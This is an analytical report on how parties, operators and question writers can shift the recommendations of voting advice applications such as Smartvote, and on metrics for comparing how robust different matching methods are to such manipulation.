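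Of the four strategies, the team rates only calibration as both highly likely and high in impact, though it calls these ratings subjective. A party can use calibration without data or software, and no candidate has to change sides on any question. Each answer stays so close to the candidate's real position that outsiders would struggle to prove manipulation.

### Fielding more candidates

A party that diversifies fields more candidates to gain more places in voters' recommendations. Suppose two parties are equally close to a voter, one with 10 candidates and the other with 30. If each candidate has the same chance of a place in the top *k*, the larger party fills three quarters of the places on average. Its candidates will also differ slightly in their answers, so one of them is likely to be close to almost any voter in the party's part of the spectrum. The party benefits, but its candidates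 compete with each other for places, so each may become less visible.

Smartvote ranks individual candidates, with no built-in limit on how many places in the ranking one party can take. A Swiss list can have only as many names as the canton has seats, but a party can enter more candidates by submitting several lists. This breaks no rule and requires no false answers, though the party must recruit people who are willing to stand and to answer 75 questions.

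The evidence for the 345% gain is weaker than the evidence for the two strategies above, because it rests on a correlation. The team compared each Zurich party's number of candidates per percentage point of the vote with its ratio of visibility to vote share. Parties with many candidates for their size were recommended disproportionately often. But these parties may also differ from others in ways that raise their visibility, such as giving milder answers.

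The Evangelical People's Party won 2.0% of the national vote in 2023 but had 8.5% of the visibility under L2. When the team recalculated the rankings with agreement count, using the same candidates and voters, its share fell to 6.1%, so part of the surplus came from the formula. The remaining share was still three times the party's vote share, which could be because it had many candidates or because its positions appeal to Smartvote's users. Adding artificial candidates to a party, or removing real ones, and recalculating the rankings would directly test the effect of candidate numbers.

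### Making a list more uniform

List centralization concerns the separate ranking of lists. In 2023, Smartvote calculated a match between the voter and each candidate on a list, then averaged the matches. This favoured lists whose candidates all answered alike. For example, a voter might want spending on some item to stay the same, which is coded as 50. Suppose both candidates on one list also answer 50, while the two candidates on another list answer 0 and 100. Both lists average 50, but the first gets a match of 100% and the second only 50%.

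Berdoz and colleagues measured each list's spread as the standard deviation of its candidates' answers to each question, averaged over all questions. They compared spread with list visibility in Zurich, Bern and St. Gallen and found a bias towards uniform lists, whose candidates give similar answers. They did not simulate a party deliberately making its list more uniform, so they give no figure for the gain. They rate both the likelihood and the impact of this manipulation as low.

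A party with one list has to choose between uniform answers, which help the list, and varied answers, which help its candidates cover more voters. A party with several lists can get both benefits by keeping answers uniform within each list and varying them between lists.

Smartvote has since changed this calculation too. According to smartvote, the tool now averages the candidates' answers to each question and compares this "list answer" with the voter's. Both lists in the example above now get 100%. A list no longer gains an advantage when its candidates give the same answers, but a deeply divided list can look moderate, as the second list does when it matches the voter perfectly even though neither of its candidates resembles that voter.

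### Would the gains survive a real campaign?

These calculations all hold the other parties' behaviour fixed, but the parties cannot all triple their share of visibility at once. If every candidate gave only mild answers, a voter with plain answers and equal weights would see candidates ranked by the number of questions on which they took the voter's side. No party would keep the advantage of calibration, and voters could no longer tell firm supporters of a policy from lukewarm ones. Yet a party that kept giving plain answers while the others calibrated would probably lose visibility under L2. The simulated gain is therefore best understood as the benefit of calibrating before other parties do, and as a measure of the pressure on them to follow.

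Public scrutiny is a better defence against optimized answers than against calibration. Answers on Smartvote stay attached to a candidate's name, and the political scientist Andreas Ladner has argued that Swiss voters increasingly treat them as electoral promises. An optimized set of answers could therefore commit a candidate to policies that the candidate or party opposes. Calibration carries almost no such risk, because members of parliament vote yes or no, and someone who answered "rather yes" and then votes yes has kept the promise.

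Researchers have compared these promises with how members later voted. In *The Strength of Promissory Representation*, Schwarz, Schädel and Ladner (2009) selected 34 Smartvote questions that later came up in the lower house and compared members' answers with what they did in parliament between 2003 and 2009. Etter and colleagues did a similar study of 181 members elected in 2011. For each parliamentary vote, they trained a statistical model to predict members' votes from their Smartvote answers. On the 1,000 most predictable votes, the median member departed from the prediction 0.3% of the time, and the least consistent member 3.75%.

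That is some reassurance that candidates don't switch sides to get elected, but it is little evidence about calibration. The models learned from the same members' answers and votes, so if a whole party answered "rather yes" and then voted yes, the models would learn this as the normal pattern. Choosing the most predictable votes also excludes those where answers and behaviour were hardest to reconcile.

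### Do candidates answer strategically?

Mild answers alone are not evidence of manipulation, and the Smartvote data give some reason to think few candidates were exploiting the formula. In Zurich, an artificial candidate achieved twice the visibility of the best real one, which would have been unlikely if many candidates had already optimized their answers. Left-wing candidates in the 2011 data also tended to agree strongly on the issues that divided candidates most, even though L2 generally penalizes strong answers.

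Etter and colleagues note, however, that some Swiss parties had publicly admitted giving their candidates guidelines for answering the questionnaire. The guidelines may have served only to keep candidates in line with the party programme, but a party that already issues them could easily add an instruction to avoid plain answers.

The clearest evidence of misleading answers comes from Germany, where parties can label themselves neutral on a statement and add a written explanation. *Read between the lines* (Dieing and Siefken, 2025) examined the neutral answers in 20 municipal voting advice applications from 2024. Parties often claimed to be neutral while their explanation revealed a position, which Dieing and Siefken call hedging. Parties hedged more often when a statement involved a trade-off between two policies. Neutral words, temporal adverbs and the German verb form for "would" and "could"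 helped predict which neutral answers concealed a position.

Hedging can benefit a party for the same reason as calibration. Wahl-O-Mat gives half credit for a neutral answer, so a party scores higher by staying neutral than by taking a side whenever fewer than half of the voters who take a side agree with it. StemWijzer gives no such credit. *Read between the lines* shows that labels and explanations often conflict, which makes the labels unreliable whatever the motive. Some parties may have been trying to gain matches, while others may have found no answer that suited them on a question about a trade-off.

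Candidates have a motive to use voting advice applications strategically, according to Dumont, Kies and Fivaz. The applications reach undecided voters whom a candidate's own social media accounts rarely reach, and they let candidates stand out from others in their party. They also force candidates to take positions on sensitive issues that they might prefer to avoid. Candidates on Smartvote cannot skip a question, so a mild answer is the closest they can get to not taking a position.

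It is less clear whether standing out wins votes. In *Party and Candidate Strategies in Voting Advice Applications Over Time*, Hansen combined Danish candidates' answers with official results from three general elections and two local ones between 2011 and 2019. Candidates who departed from their party's most common position gained no discernible benefit in general elections but did benefit in local ones. Many of them may have disagreed with their party, so the result reflects the benefit of differing from the party, whether or not their answers were honest.

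## How much can platform operators and question writers change the advice?

Platform operators and question writers make choices that can shift a tool's recommendations without changing anyone's answers. Berdoz and colleagues examined seven of these choices, again using the Smartvote data. For most, they kept the recorded answers from 2023, changed one setting, recalculated the rankings and compared each party's or candidate's visibility before and after.

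| Choice | Made by | Highest estimated gain in visibility |
|---|---|---|
| Matching method | Operator | 105% for a party |
| Numerical weights | Operator | about 15% for a party |
| Displayed percentage | Operator | No estimate |
| Tie-breaking rule | Operator | 210% for a candidate |
| Question order | Operator | 6% for a party |
| Selection of questions | Question writer | 261% for a party |
| Correlated questions | Question writer | No estimate |

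These figures are estimates of what someone could do. Berdoz and colleagues present no evidence that Politools or any other operator has made one of these choices to help a party.

### The matching method

The team ranked the same candidates for the same voters with seven matching methods. Smartvote used one of them, a version of L1 with a bonus for strong agreement, until 2010, before it adopted L2. The table shows the visibility of six parties in 2023 under this method and four others.

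| Party | L1 with bonus | L2 | L1 | Agreement count | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social Democrats | 21.8% | 14.8% | 16.7% | 18.8% | 23.2% |
| Greens | 20.1% | 12.3% | 14.2% | 16.5% | 23.3% |
| Green Liberals | 9.9% | 15.1% | 14.2% | 13.0% | 15.8% |
| The Centre | 13.1% | 21.9% | 19.7% | 16.1% | 14.7% |
| Evangelical People's Party | 4.9% | 8.5% | 7.5% | 6.1% | 5.4% |
| Swiss People's Party | 9.0% | 6.4% | 7.3% | 8.3% | 4.4% |

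The 105% figure in the overview is for the Swiss People's Party, whose visibility more than doubles when the method changes from the Mahalanobis distance to L1 with bonus. None of the voting advice applications in the team's comparison uses the Mahalanobis distance, so an operator who switched to it would attract attention. Among the methods that real tools have used, the largest difference in visibility for any of the eight biggest parties is 74%, for the Evangelical People's Party.

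Changing the distance measure mostly shifts visibility between the centre and the wings. L1 with bonus assigns a distance of 0 to two people who both answer "yes" but 75 to two people who both answer "rather yes", so it favours candidates who give plain answers, whereas L2 favours those who give mild ones. If Smartvote had switched from L1 with bonus to L2 in 2023, the Centre's visibility would have risen by 68% and the Social Democrats' would have fallen by a third. Smartvote actually made the switch more than a decade earlier, with different questions, candidates and users, so we cannot infer from these figures who gained from it at the time.

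Researchers had found that voting advice is sensitive to how it is calculated before anyone framed this as a security problem. In *The design effects of voting advice applications*, Louwerse and Rosema (2014) used the answers of real StemWijzer users to recalculate their advice under other spatial models. A spatial model places voters and parties as points in a space, such as a left–right axis or a space with one dimension per question, and defines the distance between them. A majority of users would have received different advice under another model. How often a given party came first also depended strongly on the model, so the individual changes did not fully cancel out.

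### Answer options, weights and percentages

An operator also decides how finely people can answer. Rosema and Louwerse (2016), in *Response Scales in Voting Advice Applications*, used data from De Stem Van, a Dutch tool for the 2014 local elections in which users and parties answered on a slider from 0 to 100. They grouped these answers into fewer steps and recalculated the L2 matches of 7,318 users. The top party stayed the same for 73% of users with five steps, 64% with three and 49% with two. They regard the effect as a minimum, because people might also answer differently if they saw fewer options.

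The weights assigned to the importance buttons matter much less. Smartvote shows them only on a separate page, so most users probably never see them. The ETH team replaced the usual weights of 2 and 0.5 with stronger ones (10 and 0.1) in one simulation and weaker ones (about 1.11 and 0.9) in another. Both simulations included only voters who had weighted at least one question. The stronger weights helped parties on the left and right, and the weaker ones helped centre parties, with gains of at most about 15%.

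This effect is small for such a drastic change in the weights. L2 squares the weights, so an important question normally counts 16 times as much as an unimportant one. It counts 10,000 times as much in the simulation with strong weights and about 1.5 times as much in the one with weak weights. The effect across all users would be even smaller, because the weights don't affect people who never press the buttons.

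An operator can change the displayed match percentages without changing the ranking, as long as closer candidates still get higher numbers. Suppose a candidate's L2 distance from a voter is 45% of the largest possible distance. Smartvote's old formula turns this into a match of 55%. If the operator squared the 45% before subtracting it from one, the same candidate would have a match of about 80%.

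Berdoz and colleagues found that many voters' best match was below 70%, and that the typical figure differed by party, so supporters of some parties see less encouraging results than others. They did not test how voters react to match percentages, though a voter might take a candidate more seriously if the match is shown as 80%. smartvote warns users that a 70% match does not mean identical answers on 70% of the questions.

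### Ties and question order

Smartvote really did break ties by surname, in alphabetical order, so here the team was studying the tool's actual practice.

Ties are hard to avoid. On the short version with 30 questions, an L1 distance with equal weights can take only 121 different values, and an L2 distance at most 481. Zurich had far more candidates than either number, so every Zurich voter who answered all 30 questions without weighting any of them had ties in their ranking. A tie affects which candidates a voter sees only if it falls across the top-*k* cut-off.

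To measure the effect, the team compared the surname rule with one that shares contested places equally among tied candidates. If three candidates tie for one remaining place, the equal rule gives it to each of them for a third of the voters concerned. The surname rule gives it to the same candidate every time, who gains 200% compared with the equal rule. The largest gain the team found for a real candidate was 210%.

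An operator would struggle to help a party by ordering tied candidates alphabetically by surname, because every sizeable party has surnames from all over the alphabet. Breaking ties by party name or list number would work better, though the team did not simulate this. Smartvote's switch to L1 has probably made ties more frequent, since L1 produces fewer distinct distances. Smartvote's description of its current method contains no rule for ties.

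Question order matters because people tire. The team found that the share of Smartvote users who answered a question fell steadily with its position:

share answering question *t* = 96% − 0.12% · *t*

About 96% of voters answered questions at the start of the questionnaire and 87% at the end. The simulation used only voters who had answered all 75 questions, so that every answer was known. It moved the questions most favourable to a particular party to the front, then randomly deleted answers at the rates given by the formula, so that unfavourable questions lost more answers. The largest average gain over ten runs was about 6%.

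The gain is small because most voters answer even the last question. But the simulation accounts only for skipped questions. An early question about crime might also change how people answer a later one about immigration, and the simulation could not capture this because it reused answers that voters had given in the original order.

### Choosing the questions

Question selection affects a party's visibility more than any of the operator's choices do. Walgrave, Nuytemans and Pepermans measured this effect in *Voting Aid Applications and the Effect of Statement Selection* (2009), using material from Doe De Stemtest, the Flemish public broadcaster's voting advice application. Before the 2007 Belgian election, its makers shortlisted 50 statements and used 36 of them in the final tool. A random sample of 1,000 Dutch-speaking Belgians responded to all 50 in a telephone survey.

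Walgrave and colleagues randomly drew 500,000 of the roughly 937 billion possible selections of 36 statements from a list of 50. For each selection, they found the party closest to each of the 1,000 respondents and counted how often each party came first. Depending on the selection, the Christian Democratic alliance came first for 5% to 32% of respondents, the liberal alliance for 0.3% to 23%, and the far-right Vlaams Belang for 4% to 26%.

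Results at the ends of these ranges are rare. The Christian Democrats averaged 16.0%, with a standard deviation of 4.1 percentage points, so about two thirds of the selections gave them between 12% and 20%. A maker who chooses blindly from a balanced shortlist should expect roughly this much variation, but one who searches for a favourable selection can aim for the extremes. When the researchers weighted each statement according to how much space the parties' manifestos devoted to its issue, the average standard deviation across parties rose from 4.3 to 5.5 points.

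The shortlist itself leaned strongly towards the socialist alliance, which came first for 39.2% of respondents on average but won only 16.3% of the Flemish vote. A tool that compares policy positions need not reproduce an election result, because people also vote for leaders and out of habit. Still, whoever writes the shortlist has a large influence on the advice before anyone picks the final 36 statements.

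Berdoz and colleagues searched for the subset of Smartvote's 75 questions that would most increase each party's visibility, using the 2023 data from St. Gallen, a canton with 12 seats and 27,421 voters in the dataset. Even a 12-question questionnaire can be chosen in about 26 trillion ways, so they used a greedy search, which always takes the best next step and never reconsiders an earlier one.

Such a search first finds the single question that gives the party the highest visibility. It then tries adding each of the other 74, keeps the best one, and repeats. Reaching 12 questions takes only 834 trials. The gain has to shrink towards the end, because the search runs out of helpful questions and finishes with the original full questionnaire. The Greens did best with 12 questions, which raised their visibility by 120%. The highest gain for any party was 261%.

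A question writer would find this hard to copy, because the search used voters' and candidates' recorded answers, which do not exist when the questions are being drafted. The writer could use opinion polls and party programmes instead, but these are less precise. A questionnaire of 12 questions would also look strange on a platform that normally asks 45 to 75. For these reasons, 261% is probably too high for a tool of normal length. However, a dishonest writer could invent new questions, whereas the search could choose only among those that Smartvote had tried to balance.

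Established tools can also give the same person different advice. Walgrave and colleagues cite Kleinnijenhuis and Krouwel's comparison of two Dutch tools, StemWijzer and Kieskompas, before the 2006 election. Only 43% of the people who used both got the same advice. StemWijzer recommended the Socialist Party to 28% of participants and Kieskompas to 12%. The tools also had different answer scales and matching methods, so differences in their questions may not explain the whole gap.

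### Counting an issue twice

A question writer can give an issue more influence by asking about it again, without changing the weights. In the example below, the third question is the negation of the first.

| Question | Voter | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should the state raise the retirement age? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Should cities ban cars from their centres? | Yes | No | Yes |
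| Should the state leave the retirement age as it is? | No | No | Yes |

On the first two questions, each candidate agrees with the voter once and disagrees once, so they tie with an L1 distance of 100. The third question adds nothing to A's distance and 100 to B's. A now wins under L1, L2 and agreement count, although nobody has revealed a new opinion.

Repeating the pension question gives it extra weight that the voter didn't ask for. Under L1 and agreement count, the effect is the same as marking the question as important. Under L2, it is the same as giving the question a weight of √2, or about 1.4.

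An exact negation is easy to spot, but related questions have a similar but weaker effect. In the 2023 Smartvote data, voters' answers to some pairs of questions had a correlation of around 0.8, where 1 means one answer perfectly predicts the other. Topics with several such questions have extra influence on the ranking, which helps parties whose positions on them are popular. Berdoz and colleagues did not estimate how much visibility a party could gain.

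Asking several questions about one issue can be good practice. The makers of Doe De Stemtest deliberately wrote more statements about important issues, such as welfare and immigration, than about minor ones, such as EU affairs. Voters probably care more about welfare than about the EU, so it makes sense to ask more about it. But someone who wanted to help an anti-immigration party could also add immigration questions and justify them by saying that the issue is important to voters.

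### Telling manipulation from ordinary design

Every tool needs a formula, a scale and a set of questions, and an operator can defend most of the options on grounds unrelated to party politics. For example, the seemingly arbitrary penalties in L1 with bonus give no answer an advantage if voters use all the options equally often. For each answer that a candidate can give to a question with five options, the distances to the five possible voter answers add up to 650. Under plain L1, the total is 250 for an answer at either end of the scale and only 150 for the middle one, so a candidate in the middle starts out closer to the average voter.

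An operator could justify using the Mahalanobis distance even more easily, as a remedy for double counting, because it reduces the influence of questions whose answers are correlated. In the 2023 data, it would give the Swiss People's Party less visibility than any of the other six methods. Nobody could tell from the formula whether the operator cared about double counting or disliked that party.

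Comparing a choice of statements with the alternatives is more informative than guessing at motives. Walgrave and colleagues compared the 36 statements that Doe De Stemtest used with their 500,000 random selections. The result was close to the average for every party, which is good evidence that nobody had picked those 36 from the shortlist for partisan reasons, though this comparison cannot show whether the shortlist itself was fair.

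*A perfect match?* (2014) compared the same Belgian tool with an outside standard by measuring how often it matched voters with the parties closest to them on a left–right scale. The tool's output resembled what that standard predicted. But left–right closeness is also a contestable standard, and it would disadvantage a party whose main appeal is on an issue that cuts across left and right.

### What publication, experts and the public can check

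A published formula helps outsiders catch a secret change to the ranking, but they can't calculate visibility without the voters' answers, which the ETH team had to get from Politools. Publishing the questionnaire has a similar limitation, since it doesn't show readers the questions that the makers rejected.

Smartvote's team selects and rewords the proposals that become its questions. It starts collecting them months before an election from party and government websites, media coverage and the public. For the 2019 federal election it collected more than 1,500, and at most 5% of them became separate questions in the final set of 75. Academic experts and selected users check the draft questionnaire. According to smartvote, outside suggestions are not binding, and judging which topics are important is subjective.

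Expert reviewers can catch loaded wording, missing topics and near-duplicates. They will find it much harder to notice when a seemingly neutral selection favours a party, because that depends on how voters answer. Political scientists from four universities balanced the Belgian shortlist by issue and direction and tested it on students, and the parties accepted it. Selections from that list still produced the range of 5% to 32% for the Christian Democrats.

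Two Swiss municipalities have tried giving the public a larger role in writing or choosing the questions. In Köniz, participants rated 100 questions from participants and 40 from local parties, and these ratings determined which 52 went into the local Smartvote questionnaire, according to *Ergebnisbericht Demokratiefabrik Köniz* (2021). *Participatory smartvote Lenzburg*, from the Bern University of Applied Sciences (BFH), describes a similar plan for Lenzburg, where citizens were to develop much of the questionnaire in workshops and forums and BFH would check its quality.

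Letting people propose and rate questions shifts power from the editorial team to those who take part. In Köniz, 201 people wrote comments and 108 proposed new questions or improvements. A local party could probably persuade a few dozen supporters to submit questions and rate each other's proposals highly. With so few participants, those supporters could decide which questions every voter in the municipality answers.

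## How is the robustness of a matching method measured?

Answer calibration, answer optimization and an operator's choice of formula all depend on the matching method. Berdoz and colleagues therefore compared seven methods on nine metrics, using the 2023 Smartvote data. Only two metrics come from simulating an attack. The other seven measure a bias that someone could exploit, how evenly a method spreads its recommendations, or how well those recommendations suit the voters.

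### The four less familiar methods

The seven methods include L1, L2 and agreement count. The other four need a definition before their scores make sense.

Angular distance treats a set of answers as a direction. It shifts the scale so that the neutral value of 50 becomes 0, multiplies by the voter's weights, and measures the angle between the voter and the candidate:

angle = arccos( Σ *v′c′* / (√Σ *v′*² · √Σ *c′*²) ), with *v′* = *w* · (*v* − 50) and *c′* = *w* · (*c* − 50)

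An angle of 0° is a perfect match. Weakening all of a candidate's answers by the same proportion doesn't change the angle. In the earlier three-question example, the voter answered (100, 0, 100), candidate A (100, 100, 100) and candidate B (75, 25, 25). A won under L1 and B won under L2, but they tie under the angular distance, both at 70.5°, because each takes the voter's side on two of the three questions.

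The hybrid method, which EUVox used in 2014, combines two theories of how people vote. Under the proximity theory, voters prefer the candidate whose position is nearest to their own. Under the directional theory, they prefer a candidate who is on their side and holds the position firmly. According to *Matching voters to parties*, voting advice applications mostly follow the proximity theory, with some directional elements. The hybrid method gives both equal weight. EUVox used a table of penalties, but one formula reproduces every entry:

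hybrid distance on one question = |*v* − *c*| + 50 − (*v* − 50)(*c* − 50) / 50

The last term reduces the distance between two people on the same side, and reduces it more when both answers are strong. Two people who answer "yes" are 0 apart, two who answer "rather yes" are 37.5 apart, and a "yes" and a "no" are 200 apart. *Matching voters with political parties and candidates* (Mendez, 2012) compared the performance of four matching algorithms, and Berdoz and colleagues cite it for the hybrid method.

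L1 with bonus adds 100 to the ordinary L1 distance whenever two answers differ. If the answers are identical, the distance is 0 when both are at the same end of the scale, 75 when both are mild, and 100 when both are neutral.

The Mahalanobis distance adjusts for how candidates' answers vary:

distance = √( (**v** − **c**)ᵀ S⁻¹ (**v** − **c**) )

Here **v** − **c** is the list of gaps between voter and candidate, and S is the covariance matrix, a table that records how much the candidates' answers to each question vary and how far the answers to each pair of questions vary together. The formula is easier to follow with two questions. If *a* and *b* are the gaps in standard deviations and *r* is the correlation between the questions, the squared distance is

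(*a*² − 2*rab* + *b*²) / (1 − *r*²)

Suppose the correlation is 0.8. A candidate one standard deviation above the voter on both questions has a squared distance of 1.1. A candidate one above on the first and one below on the second has a squared distance of 10. Disagreements that follow the usual pattern therefore add much less to the distance than unusual combinations do. The method also does not use the voter's importance weights.

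### Party bias

Party bias compares a party's visibility under one method with the median of its visibilities under the other six:

bias = (visibility − median under the other methods) / median under the other methods

The Evangelical People's Party had 8.49% of the visibility under L2. Under the other six methods it had 4.87%, 5.40%, 6.00%, 6.07%, 6.46% and 7.47%. The median of those six values is 6.035%, which is 2.455 percentage points below the L2 figure. Dividing that difference by the median gives the party a bias of +40.7% under L2.

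The same calculation for the other large parties gives L2 biases of about +38% for the Centre, +21% for the Green Liberals, +7% for the Federal Democratic Union and almost exactly 0 for the FDP. The bias is −22% for the Swiss People's Party, −24% for the Social Democrats and −31% for the Greens. Berdoz and colleagues summarise the eight parties' biases with two numbers, both of which should be close to zero. The mean bias is the average size of the biases, ignoring their signs, which is 23.0% for L2. The maximum bias is the value furthest from zero, with its sign, which is the Evangelical People's Party's +40.7%.

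These numbers estimate how much a party would gain or lose if a tool's operator adopted this method instead of a more typical one. They don't measure the effect of candidates changing their answers.

### Calibration potential and answer strength

Calibration potential is the metric that most directly tests resistance to an adversary. It is the average gain in visibility from the simulation described earlier, in which one party at a time made all its candidates' answers mild:

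calibration potential = Σ (vote share · relative gain) / Σ vote share

A second version moves all the answers to the ends of the scale. The average covers all the parties and weights each by its vote share, leaving out votes for candidates who did not take part in Smartvote. The Swiss People's Party has a weight of 27.1% and the Evangelical People's Party 2.0%, so tripling the smaller party's visibility would raise the average by only about four percentage points.

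A lower calibration potential is better, and a negative value means that the tactic backfires for the average party. The two versions should be read together, because a method that discourages mild answers can still encourage exaggerated ones. In the (*b*, *d*) notation, the budget *b* covers every answer by every candidate of one party. Calibration potential measures the average effect, whereas a robustness guarantee depends on the largest one, so a low value does not rule out a large gain for a particular party.

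Answer strength correlation approaches the same weakness without simulating anything. A candidate's answer strength is the average distance from the middle of the scale:

strength = Σ |*c* − 50| / number of questions

A plain "yes" or "no" contributes 50 to a candidate's answer strength, a mild answer 25, and a neutral one on a budget question 0. The metric is the Pearson correlation between answer strength and visibility across all candidates. Because cantons differ in size, the team first multiplied each candidate's visibility by the number of candidates per seat. Zurich had 1,029 candidates for 36 seats, so its most visible candidate, with a visibility of 24.8%, gets a normalized visibility of 7.1. This candidate appears about seven times as often as under random ranking. The most visible candidate in Jura gets 2.8.

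Ideally, the correlation between answer strength and visibility is zero. A negative correlation means that candidates with milder answers appear more often. For L2 it is −0.47, so a straight-line relationship with answer strength accounts for about 22% of the variation in visibility. This is a warning sign, but it doesn't prove that calibration works, because candidates who answer mildly may also hold more popular opinions.

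### Evenness and accuracy

The Gini coefficient, best known as a measure of income inequality, shows how unevenly a method distributes visibility. With *n* for a candidate's normalized visibility and *N* for the number of candidates, its standard formula is

Gini = ΣΣ |*nᵢ* − *nⱼ*| / (2 · *N*² · average *n*)

where the double sum runs over all pairs of candidates. If all candidates were equally visible, it would be 0. If one candidate in four received all the visibility in equal parts, it would be 0.75. Berdoz and colleagues set no target for it, since a popular candidate should presumably appear more often than an unpopular one. They note that real votes are spread less evenly than Smartvote's recommendations.

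Three further metrics measure accuracy, which matters here because a method could resist every manipulation by giving useless advice.

- Party match is the share of voters whose top-ranked list belongs to the party they had named as their favourite. Higher is better.
- Party rank is the average position of the favourite party's best-placed list, scaled from 0 for first place to 1 for last. Lower is better. In a canton with 41 lists, a value of 0.1 corresponds to fifth place.
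- Strong disagreement is the rate at which voters disagree with their recommended candidates on questions they had marked as important. Lower is better.

Party match and party rank depend on the list ranking, which smartvote has since changed, so both values could differ in the current tool even with the same voters.

### How the seven methods score

| Metric | Best value | L2 | L1 | Angular | Agreement count | Mahalanobis | L1 with bonus | Hybrid |
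|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean party bias | Near 0 | 23.0% | 14.3% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 29.2% | 15.5% | 5.3% |
| Maximum party bias | Near 0 | +40.7% | +24.4% | −12.2% | +7.8% | −47.2% | −27.1% | −15.7% |
| Calibration potential, mild | Low | +207% | +46% | −27% | −36% | +305% | −81% | −55% |
| Calibration potential, strong | Low | −71% | −50% | −13% | −4% | −69% | +27% | −12% |
| Answer strength correlation | Near 0 | −0.470 | −0.280 | 0.190 | 0.256 | 0.044 | 0.583 | 0.292 |
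| Gini coefficient | No target | 0.475 | 0.373 | 0.349 | 0.317 | 0.523 | 0.387 | 0.349 |
| Party match | High | 41.0% | 41.8% | 40.2% | 35.7% | 29.0% | 37.9% | 40.2% |
| Party rank | Low | 0.103 | 0.101 | 0.109 | 0.111 | 0.142 | 0.109 | 0.106 |
| Strong disagreement | Low | 7.8% | 11.0% | 7.0% | 15.0% | 21.6% | 11.3% | 10.1% |

L2 has the second-worst party bias and the second-worst potential for mild calibration, because squaring the gaps rewards candidates who avoid the ends of the scale. L1 is better on both and matches voters with their favourite party slightly more often, so Smartvote lost no accuracy on that measure when it switched. L1 with bonus has the opposite problem to L2, as it is the only method under which exaggerating helps candidates on average.

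Under the angular distance, agreement count and the hybrid method, the average party loses visibility whether it makes all its answers mild or all of them strong. A plausible reason is that either tactic hides which issues a candidate feels strongly about, which helps match the candidate with like-minded voters. On the 60 policy questions, all-mild and all-strong answers point in exactly the same direction, so the gap between the angular scores of −27% and −13% must come from the 15 questions with finer scales.

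The hybrid method still rewards mild answers, but less than L1 does. If we again consider a voter who gives a quarter of their answers mildly, switching to mild answers under L1 brings a candidate closer to this voter if the two agree on fewer than 67% of the questions. Under the hybrid method, that threshold is 58%.

The angular and hybrid methods are slightly less accurate than L1, each matching 1.6 percentage points fewer voters with their favourite party. Agreement count matches 6.1 points fewer than L1. It has the lowest party bias, but it treats "yes" and "rather yes" as a complete mismatch, which discards a lot of information on a four-option scale.

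Scores for strong disagreement follow a different pattern, probably more because of the importance weights than the geometry. Angular and L2 score best, and both effectively square the weights. L1, agreement count, the hybrid method and L1 with bonus apply them once and do worse. The Mahalanobis distance doesn't use them and does worst. An operator who liked L1 but worried about its strong disagreement score of 11.0% could therefore try a larger weight for important questions before abandoning it.

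### Why the Mahalanobis distance looks safe on one metric

The Mahalanobis distance has the worst calibration potential in the table, with an average gain of 305%, which raises visibility to about four times its original level. Yet it also has the best answer strength correlation, at 0.044. Judged by that number alone, candidates would gain nothing by softening their answers.

The correlation is based on the candidates' actual answers, whereas calibration potential is based on the rankings after a whole party has changed its answers. The two agree for most methods, because one party's answers do not affect the distance between a voter and other parties' candidates. They do affect it under the Mahalanobis distance, which uses a covariance matrix calculated from all the candidates' answers.

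Suppose four candidates answer a question with 0, 0, 100 and 100, and the two who answered 100 belong to a party that changes its answer to 75. The variance of the answers falls from 2,500 to about 1,406. On that question alone, every squared gap now counts 1.8 times as much, including for the two candidates who did not change their answers. A party that softens its answers to 75 questions at once changes the measure in this way on many of them.

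When Berdoz and colleagues recalculated the correlation after making one party's answers mild, it fell below −0.6, though the value varied by party. They hypothesize that the calibrated candidates gain so many extra recommendations because the matrix changes. They did not run the simple check of holding the old matrix fixed. Whatever the cause, someone choosing a method by the correlation would have picked the one most open to calibration.

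### Weaknesses of the metrics

A method's party bias score depends on which other methods are in the comparison. The score is low when the method resembles the other six, so an operator could lower L2's score by adding several variants of L2 to the list. The ranking also changes if each party's visibility is compared with the share of Smartvote users who named it as their favourite. L1 with bonus then has the smallest total gap across the eight parties, 33 percentage points, although its mean bias in the table is the third worst. L2 has the largest, 47 points. This baseline is no more neutral than the first, because people also choose parties for reasons other than policy, but L2 does badly on both.

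The favourite party is a doubtful standard of accuracy for the same reason, and because it assumes that voters already know who represents them best. A poor method can also score nearly as well as a sophisticated one. A tool that put a Social Democratic list first for every user would score 27.6% on party match, because that share of users preferred the Social Democrats. The Mahalanobis distance scores only slightly higher, at 29.0%. Party rank is also flawed because it uses only the best-placed of a party's lists, so a party with many lists has more chances to look well matched.

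Bachmann, van der Weijden and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the Recommendation Certainty in Candidate-Based Voting Advice Applications*, avoid the favourite party altogether. They ask how many of the candidates recommended to a voter who stops early would still be recommended after all 75 questions:

accuracy = candidates in both sets of recommendations / *k*

If 27 of a Zurich voter's 36 early recommendations remain after the full questionnaire, the accuracy is 75%. This measure is useful because about 76% of Smartvote users don't finish the questionnaire. But it treats the full questionnaire's result under L1 as the truth, so it cannot show whether L1 is better than another method. The study's sampling would still be worth copying. It used 1,122 Zurich voters selected to match the canton's population by gender, age and political position, which reduces the skew of Smartvote's user base.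 The seven-method comparison used the skewed data without correction.

Calibration potential covers only one scenario, in which a single party changes its answers by the same rule on every question while all the others keep theirs. A cleverer party would soften some answers and keep others firm, depending on the voters it wanted to reach. That is close to answer optimization, which has no metric of its own even though Berdoz and colleagues name it among the three high-risk vulnerabilities that depend on the method. Running their existing search program under all seven methods and reporting the visibility of the best artificial candidate would show how much a determined attacker could gain under each.

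Question selection and the number of candidates have no metric either, although they produced the largest gains for parties in the team's overview, at 261% and 345%. They have none because the nine metrics are meant for comparing matching methods, but nobody has checked whether some methods limit these gains better than others. One could test this by repeating the greedy search for favourable questions under each method, or by adding candidates to a party and recalculating.

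Astante and colleagues tested Politiken's Danish tool by deleting questions at random. Removing a single question that users had marked as important changed the top result for more than half of the simulated users. Averaged over important, neutral and unimportant questions, one deletion changed the recommended party for 21.6%. They also compared the order of the top *k* candidates before and after changing a penalty. Visibility ignores this order, so a candidate in Zurich could fall from first place to 36th without any change in visibility. When three candidates were displayed, adding 3 to one of the penalties for identical or nearly identical answers produced a list whose rank correlation with the original was only about 0.6, where 1 means the same order. With 15 candidates, the correlation was almost 0.9.

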